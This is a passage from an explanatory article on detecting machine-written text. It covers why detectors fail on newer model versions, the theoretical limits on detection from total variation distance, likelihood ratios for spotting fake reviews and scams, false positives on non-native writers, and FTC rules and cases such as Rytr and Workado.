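A detector's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it still works. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onwards, while one trained only on Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model, still caught 86% of rewrites by the much later Qwen3.8. Similarity of vocabulary was a better guide. The more two versions differed in how often they used each word, the worse a detector trained on one worked on the other (rank correlation −0.85). An investigator can measure this difference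 as soon as a new model comes out by having it write some sample texts.

Retraining on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites raised the detection rate from 3.8% to 97.4%. But people don't all switch to the newest model at once, and detectors trained on three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Screening therefore has to cover both old and new models, and Nakajima and Mizuno tried several ways of doing this.

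| Screen covering all 23 versions | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| One detector trained on a mixture | 0.8% | 33.8% |
| 23 detectors, flagging if any one does | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| The same 23 with stricter thresholds | about 1% | about 17% |

The last option seems the best of the three. It caught a median of 99.3% of rewrites across all versions, but someone has to train and maintain a detector for each.

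Commercial developers face the same problem. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram 3.3.2 flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 34% of its abstracts. A Pangram version released in May did much better, which suggests that the detector took about two months to adapt. The company reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text at the time, perhaps because it used longer texts or different prompts.

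All these figures come from scientific abstracts, which are longer and more uniform than posts or reviews. The sudden failures could look different on a social media site, where the prompts vary more.

### Retraining without labels

Retraining a detector normally requires labelled text from the new generator. Ren and colleagues instead used known human texts and an unlabelled batch of the texts being checked. They trained a classifier to label all the known human texts as human while giving that label to as few texts in the batch as possible. The human texts in the batch resemble the known ones, so the classifier has to label them human too. Any texts it can separate from the human ones are presumably machine-written.

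This worked well on single sentences from abstracts. An ordinary detector trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught 55% of sentences by gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model. The adapted detector did about as well as one trained on labelled sentences from gpt-oss-120b. The method suits a platform, which has large batches of recent posts, better than a person who has received one odd email.

However, it can mistake any new kind of writing for machine text. If football fans have picked up a new slang word since the known human texts were written, the classifier can use that word to separate their posts from those texts. Ren and colleagues measured the effect of such changes by pretending that language models had arrived in 2010. An ordinary detector trained on abstracts from that year wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from 2010 and 27% of those from 2020. The word-frequency method of estimating the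 machine-written share gave 2.3% for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020, when the true share was practically zero.

Human text from just before ChatGPT is only about four years old, so the error today may be smaller, unless chatbots have made people's writing change faster. A reversed version of the method, which starts from known machine text instead of human text, wrongly flagged only about 10% of human sentences in both years, but it was worse at catching machine text.

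### The limit for a single text

Some errors would remain even if a detector's developers knew exactly how people and the generator write. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, treat a human text as a random draw from one distribution and a machine text as a random draw from another. The total variation distance from the section on automated accounts, $TV$, is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so at any threshold

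$$\text{true-positive rate} \le \text{false-positive rate} + TV$$

If the total variation distance $TV$ between human and machine texts is 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts. If 1% of messages were machine-written, at most about 18% of the messages it flagged would be machine-written.

The limit on AUC follows from the same inequality, because AUC is the area under a graph of the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. With a $TV$ of 0.2, the highest possible graph starts at 0.2, rises in a straight line to 1 at a false-positive rate of 0.8, and then stays at 1. The area is 0.48 under the sloped part and 0.2 under the flat part, so the AUC is at most 0.68. The same steps for any $TV$ give the earlier formula, $\frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$.

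The limit is a theorem, but to conclude that detection will keep getting harder, Sadasivan and colleagues must also assume that better models write more like people. They estimated that $TV$ was smaller for larger versions of GPT-2. To make the calculation possible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and ignored differences within each group, which discarded most of the information about word choice.

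In Dawkins and colleagues' study of tweets, the more capable model was harder to detect only after both models had been trained to imitate people. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o was slightly easier to detect than the smallest Llama (99.9% compared with 99.0%). After both were fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets, GPT-4o was harder to detect (71.6% compared with 83.8%).

The same study shows that real detectors can fall well short of the theoretical limit. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This? Turing, Total Variation, and the Mathematics of AI-Text Detection*, explains that no detector's accuracy can exceed $(1 + TV)/2$ on an equal mix of human and machine text. One detector reached 71.6% accuracy on the fine-tuned GPT-4o's tweets, so $TV$ was at least about 0.43 and the limit on AUC was at least 0.84. The tweets were therefore detectable, and GPTZero did no better than chance on them because it couldn't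 recognise this generator.

### The reply about many texts

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues accept this limit for a single text but prove that enough texts can overcome it. Their example is a Twitter account. Suppose that tweets of a certain kind make up 40% of what people post and 60% of what a model posts. One tweet is weak evidence of who wrote it. But of 133 independent tweets, a person would post about 53 of this kind and the model about 80. An investigator who suspected any account with at least 67 such tweets would misclassify about 1% of human accounts and about 1% of model accounts.

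The paper gives a formula for the number of independent texts that is enough for the best detector to reach an AUC of $A$:

$$n \ge \frac{1}{TV^2}\ln\frac{2}{1-A}$$

| $TV$ for one text | Highest possible AUC for one text | Texts needed for an AUC of 0.99 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 34 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 133 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 530 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 2,120 |

Halving the distance quadruples the number of texts needed. The proof assumes that the best detector always reaches the limit on AUC, which is true only for special pairs of distributions. Without this assumption, the guarantee for a $TV$ of 0.2 requires 231 texts instead of 133.

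Sometimes far fewer texts are enough. Suppose the only difference between a model and a person is that 1% of the model's posts are chatbot refusals. The formula gives a requirement of about 53,000 posts, but 459 would give a 99% chance of seeing at least one refusal.

In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues also report that a simple detector's AUC rose from 0.73 on single passages to 0.97 on pairs. Averaging two independent, normally distributed scores would raise the AUC only to 0.81, so something else about the pairs probably helped.

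### One message and a whole account

Schnell points out that the two results are compatible. The first limits what can be inferred from one text, and the second gives the number of texts needed to make up for a small distance. Only the first applies to a single review or scam message.

The second result is encouraging for accounts with hundreds of posts, but it assumes that the posts are independent and come from one source. Sadasivan and colleagues object that texts by one author are often related, which raises the number of posts needed, and that a person may write part of a bot's output. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) extends the argument to machine text that is partly human-like. If half of the text is human-like, the effective distance halves, so a detector that needed 133 posts from an account would need 530.

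Both results also assume that all people write according to one known distribution. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, analyses the case where each person has a different, unknown style. If one person in ten writes so much like the model that $TV$ is at most 0.05, any detector that catches 80% of machine texts must flag at least 75% of these people's texts, which makes the overall false-positive rate at least 7.5%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how many people write this way.

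Garland deals with single essays. More posts would help an investigator who knew exactly how the generator writes, because even small differences between its style and a person's would add up. But investigators rarely know the model, the prompt or the settings, and a person's habits may match one of the many styles a model could produce. In that case, more posts would not help.

If a bot account switches to a new model after 150 of its 300 posts, a detector that recognises only the old model will give the second half human-like scores and lower the account's average. Scoring the early and late posts separately would avoid diluting the evidence from the first half.

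## When machine-written text is evidence of fraud

How strongly machine-written text suggests fraud depends on how many honest people post it too. If half of all scam messages are machine-written, an investigator still learns nothing from the wording if half of honest messages are as well. The useful figure is the likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{\text{share of fraudulent messages that are machine-written}}{\text{share of honest messages that are machine-written}}$$

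By Bayes' rule, the odds that a machine-written message is fraudulent are the odds for any message, multiplied by the share of fraudulent messages that are machine-written and divided by the share of legitimate messages that are machine-written. Suppose that 2% of the messages on a site are scams, so the odds for any message are 2 to 98. Suppose also that half of the scams are machine-written and that a detector identifies machine-written messages without error.

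| Honest messages that are machine-written | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a machine-written message is a scam |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 10 | 17% |
| 10% | 5 | 9% |
| 30% | 1.7 | 3.3% |
| 50% | 1 | 2% |
| 60% | 0.8 | 1.7% |

The detector makes no mistakes in any of these rows. Its results become less useful only because more honest people use language models. In the last row, machine-written text is weak evidence that the writer is honest.

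A detector's mistakes matter less as more honest messages are machine-written. Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine-written messages and flags 5% of human-written ones. When 5% of honest messages are machine-written, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4.9 for fraud, about half that of a perfect detector. When 30% are, the ratio is 1.5, compared with 1.7 for a perfect detector, so improving the detector would help little.

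This calculation assumes that the detector catches the same share of machine-written text from scammers as from honest people, but scammers have more reason to disguise theirs. If the detector caught only 40% of their machine-written messages, the ratio of 1.5 would fall to 0.8, and a flagged message would be slightly less likely than average to be a scam.

### How much honest text is machine-written

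Mimecast ran its detector on 2,000 emails a month from January 2022 to March 2025, and the AI-written share was as high as 10% in a single month. The sample mixed harmless and malicious email, but 10% can serve as a rough figure for honest use. In Barracuda's data for April 2025, the machine-written share was 51% for spam and 14% for business email compromise, such as emails asking a finance director for a wire transfer. Dividing these shares by 10% would give a likelihood ratio of about 5 for spam but only 1.4 for business email compromise.

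These ratios are crude because the two companies used different detectors and different customers' email. The 10% is also a peak, so the honest share may have been lower in most months, which would make both ratios higher. But honest use has probably grown since March 2025, which would make them lower.

On LinkedIn, machine wording can only be weak evidence of fraud. Its strength depends on the share of fraudulent posts that are machine-written divided by the share of honest posts that are. The first share can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the second. If AI generates more than 40% of long posts there, as the 2026 estimate in the first section suggests, and nearly all of those posts are honest, the ratio is below 2.5.

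Machine-written reviews seem to be rarer. Pangram flagged 3% of front-page Amazon reviews in 2025. According to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, the Transparency Company analysed 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services in 2024. It judged nearly 14% of them likely fake and was highly confident that 2.3 million, about 3%, were partly or entirely AI-generated.

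If these figures are right, about 10 million reviews were fake, and language models helped to write fewer than a quarter of those even if every AI-generated review was fake. The likelihood ratio depends on how many of the 2.3 million AI-generated reviews were fake, which ABC News doesn't report. If half were, the ratio would be about 6. If only 14% were, the same share as for all reviews, it would be 1.

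### Honest people with high scores

Better detectors are less likely to harm honest writers by mistaking their text for machine-written text, but they can still harm honest writers by correctly identifying text that was generated for an innocent reason.

Machine-written text may be weaker evidence of fraud when the reviewer is writing in a second language. ABC News reports that some non-native English speakers say they use AI to make sure the language in their reviews is accurate. Suppose that half of genuine second-language reviewers do this, compared with 5% of other genuine reviewers. If half of fake reviews are machine-written, the likelihood ratio is 1 for the first group and 10 for the second. A site that treats every flag alike would then be acting against second-language reviewers on flags that are no evidence of fraud.

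The best-known evidence that detectors misclassify these writers' work comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL English test, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as machine-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had lower perplexity than the rest. This suggests that a limited vocabulary made them predictable.

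To test this explanation, the researchers had ChatGPT change the essays' word choices. When it made the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors' average false-positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When it simplified the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

The experiment showed that those detectors reacted to simple vocabulary, but the study was small and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. The two groups also differed in age and in what they wrote, so language background may not explain the whole gap.

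*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) repeated the comparison in Czech, using a newer scoring model to measure each essay's log-perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text.

| Essays | Non-native writers | Native writers |
|---|---:|---:|
| English essays from the 2023 study | 2.50 | 2.99 |
| Czech essays | 3.48 | 3.19 |
| Czech essays by advanced writers | 2.97 | 2.85 |

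The English result held up with the new model. In Czech, however, the non-native writers' text was less predictable than the native writers', although the difference between the advanced groups was not statistically significant. Al Ali and colleagues explain that a small vocabulary makes text more predictable, while grammatical errors make it less so. Czech words have many endings to get wrong, so the errors had the larger effect.

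They also tested three types of detector, including a commercial one, and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. The simplest, which used word frequencies, flagged 8.7% of the non-native essays and 6.2% of the native ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It also flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the kind of text affected its results far more than the writer's first language did.

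Help from a human editor doesn't reliably protect a second-language writer either. Park and colleagues found that editing raised some detectors' scores and lowered others', and that the scores tended to shift more when the editor had changed more. The shifts were large enough to matter in practice for seven of the 13 detectors. All the writers in the study were non-native speakers, so we can't tell from it whether native speakers would have done better.

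Length may matter more than any of this for posts and reviews. After the 2023 study, Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Universities can avoid the problem by following Turnitin's 300-word minimum, but review sites can't because most reviews are much shorter. The same paper notes anecdotal reports that people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI.

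Some tests have found no false positives. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, a commentary from a British higher-education think tank, cites a study in which a detector gave all 160 genuine student assignments a score of zero. By the rule of three, this puts the false-positive rate below about 1.9%. HEPI concludes that error rates vary widely with the tool and the sample, and are highest for students who learned English later. The Czech results show that this pattern doesn't hold in every language, but it remains a reasonable concern for short English texts.

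### What a score can add to a decision

A score can help staff decide what to check first. Suppose a site has 10,000 reviews, 2% of them fake, and its staff have time to investigate 200. Picking at random will find about 4 fakes. If half of the fakes and 5% of the honest reviews are machine-written, picking only from the machine-written reviews will find about 34. If 30% of the honest reviews are machine-written instead, it will find only 6 or 7. Checking an honest review takes a little staff time and does the customer no harm, so even a modest likelihood ratio can justify this use. But staff who check only machine-written reviews will miss the human-written fakes.

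The staff also need something to check besides the text. Trokhymovych and colleagues oppose automatic bans and want a person to review any punishment. But a reviewer who sees only the flagged posts can't do much to correct a detector's mistake, because people are poor at recognising machine-written text.

Detector scores can track fraud over time only if honest use of machine-written text is stable. Suppose the machine-written share of honest messages doubles from 5% to 10%, while scams stay at 2% of all messages and half of them are machine-written. The machine-written share of all messages rises from 5.9% to 10.8% with no increase in fraud. Mimecast acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the rise in AI-written email comes from non-native English speakers or from people who just want to improve their writing. A sudden jump for one seller, with no change for similar sellers, would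 be better evidence of fraud, because a general change in writing habits should affect them all.

A score can also be one piece of evidence among several. The next table uses invented figures for a site where 2% of reviews are fake.

| Evidence | Share of fake reviews | Share of honest reviews | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the review is fake, from this evidence alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
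| Machine-written text | 50% | 30% | 1.7 | 3.3% |
| No verified purchase | 60% | 30% | 2 | 3.9% |
| Account reviewed five of one seller's products within an hour | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 80% |

If the three kinds of evidence are independent among fake reviews and among honest ones, the investigator can multiply the ratios. A review with the last two signs has an 89% chance of being fake, and machine wording raises this to 93%. The burst of reviews provides most of the evidence, although it would reveal only a fifth of the fakes.

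Purchase verification is closer to the real question of whether the reviewer used the product. It is still weak evidence in this example, because many honest customers bought the product elsewhere and a seller can pay accomplices to buy it. Most of the reviews flagged in Pangram's Amazon study were verified purchases, so an investigator who combined the two kinds of evidence would have had little reason to suspect them.

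Platforms have much better behavioural evidence than outsiders do, and an outside researcher who has only the text has the weakest basis for accusing anyone. Amazon has said that outside companies lack "access to data signals that indicate patterns of abuse". Sherry He, a marketing professor who studies fake reviews, told ABC News that platforms should focus on how bad actors behave instead of discouraging honest customers from using AI.

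A site has a stronger case for acting on a detector's score alone if it bans machine-written text. Yelp requires reviewers to write their own reviews, while Amazon and Trustpilot allow AI-assisted reviews that reflect a genuine experience. On Yelp, a reliable detector could show that a reviewer had broken the site's rules, but not that the review was fraudulent. Pangram's chief executive told ABC News that many of the AI-generated reviews he found on Yelp seemed to come from people trying to post enough to earn its "Elite" badge.

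### What the law treats as a fake review

A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule against fake reviews has been in force since 21 October 2024. The text, attached to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), prohibits a business from writing, creating or selling a review, with or without AI, that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was.

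An earlier draft of the FTC's rule would have banned any review or testimonial by someone who "does not exist". The FTC (2024) recognised that this could also have prohibited computer-generated characters used in marketing (virtual influencers), even when they deceived nobody. It therefore limited the final rule to material misrepresentations.

The customer with the polished kettle review is not at risk under this rule, because her experience was real and FTC staff say ordinary consumers can't be liable under it for what they write. The man who sells reviews of hotels he has never visited could be liable, even though he types every word himself. A business also breaks the rule if it pays customers on condition that they write positive reviews, whether a person or a machine writes the text.

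Automation matters in one part of the rule, which covers fake signs of popularity such as followers or views generated by bots. Selling or buying them is unlawful if the seller or buyer knew or should have known they were fake, and if they are or could be used to misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose.

A business that buys reviews can be liable under the FTC rule if it should have known they were false. As examples of warning signs, FTC staff give reviews that appear too soon after purchase, an unusually large number of reviews in a very short period, and reviews that mention the wrong product. An investigator can check all three without a machine-text detector. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but only if the business knew its conduct was unlawful or the circumstances clearly implied it. Sites that merely host reviews are exempt, so the rule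 does not require them to screen reviews.

British and EU law also define the offence by the reviewer's experience. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 defines a fake review as one that purports to reflect a person's genuine experience but doesn't. Since April 2025, the Act has banned fake reviews and required sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. Since May 2022, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned businesses from submitting or commissioning false reviews, and from claiming that reviews come from real customers unless they have taken reasonable steps to check. A site could use a detector to help choose which reviews to check, but a low score wouldn't show that a reviewer was a real customer.

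### The Rytr and Workado cases

The FTC has also had to decide whether a company breaks the law by selling a tool that writes reviews. In September 2024 it published a complaint against Rytr, an AI writing service. Some Rytr users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and a December order banned it from offering any service for generating reviews. Two commissioners dissented.

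One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, later became chairman, and on 22 December 2025 the agency cancelled the order, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC reasoned that the complaint had not alleged that anyone published the reviews, or that Rytr knew or should have known that customers were using them to deceive people. It added that the tool had legitimate uses, such as producing a first draft for a customer to edit. It also cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which directed it to review past orders that might burden AI innovation.

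The decision doesn't show that Rytr's users were honest, and a future commission could return to the earlier view. It also didn't mean that the agency had stopped pursuing fake reviews. The warning letter quoted above has the same date, and its example of unlawful conduct is a company that rewards employees for getting five-star reviews from friends and family.

In the Workado case, the company advertised that its detector could tell human from AI text with over 98% accuracy across all types of text. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado lacked evidence for this claim, and the model had been tuned only for academic writing, while customers were submitting marketing copy. On non-academic AI-generated text, the detector was correct about 53% of the time.

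The FTC approved the final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may still sell its detector, but it must have and keep "competent and reliable evidence" for any claim about how well the detector works.

An FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss", but the 53% figure doesn't show this if, as the wording suggests, it is the share of AI-generated texts that the detector caught. A detector that flags 53% of machine-written text and 1% of human text is far better than a coin toss, while one that flags 53% of both is useless. A company considering a detector to find fake reviews should therefore ask for both rates, measured on reviews about as long as those its customers write.
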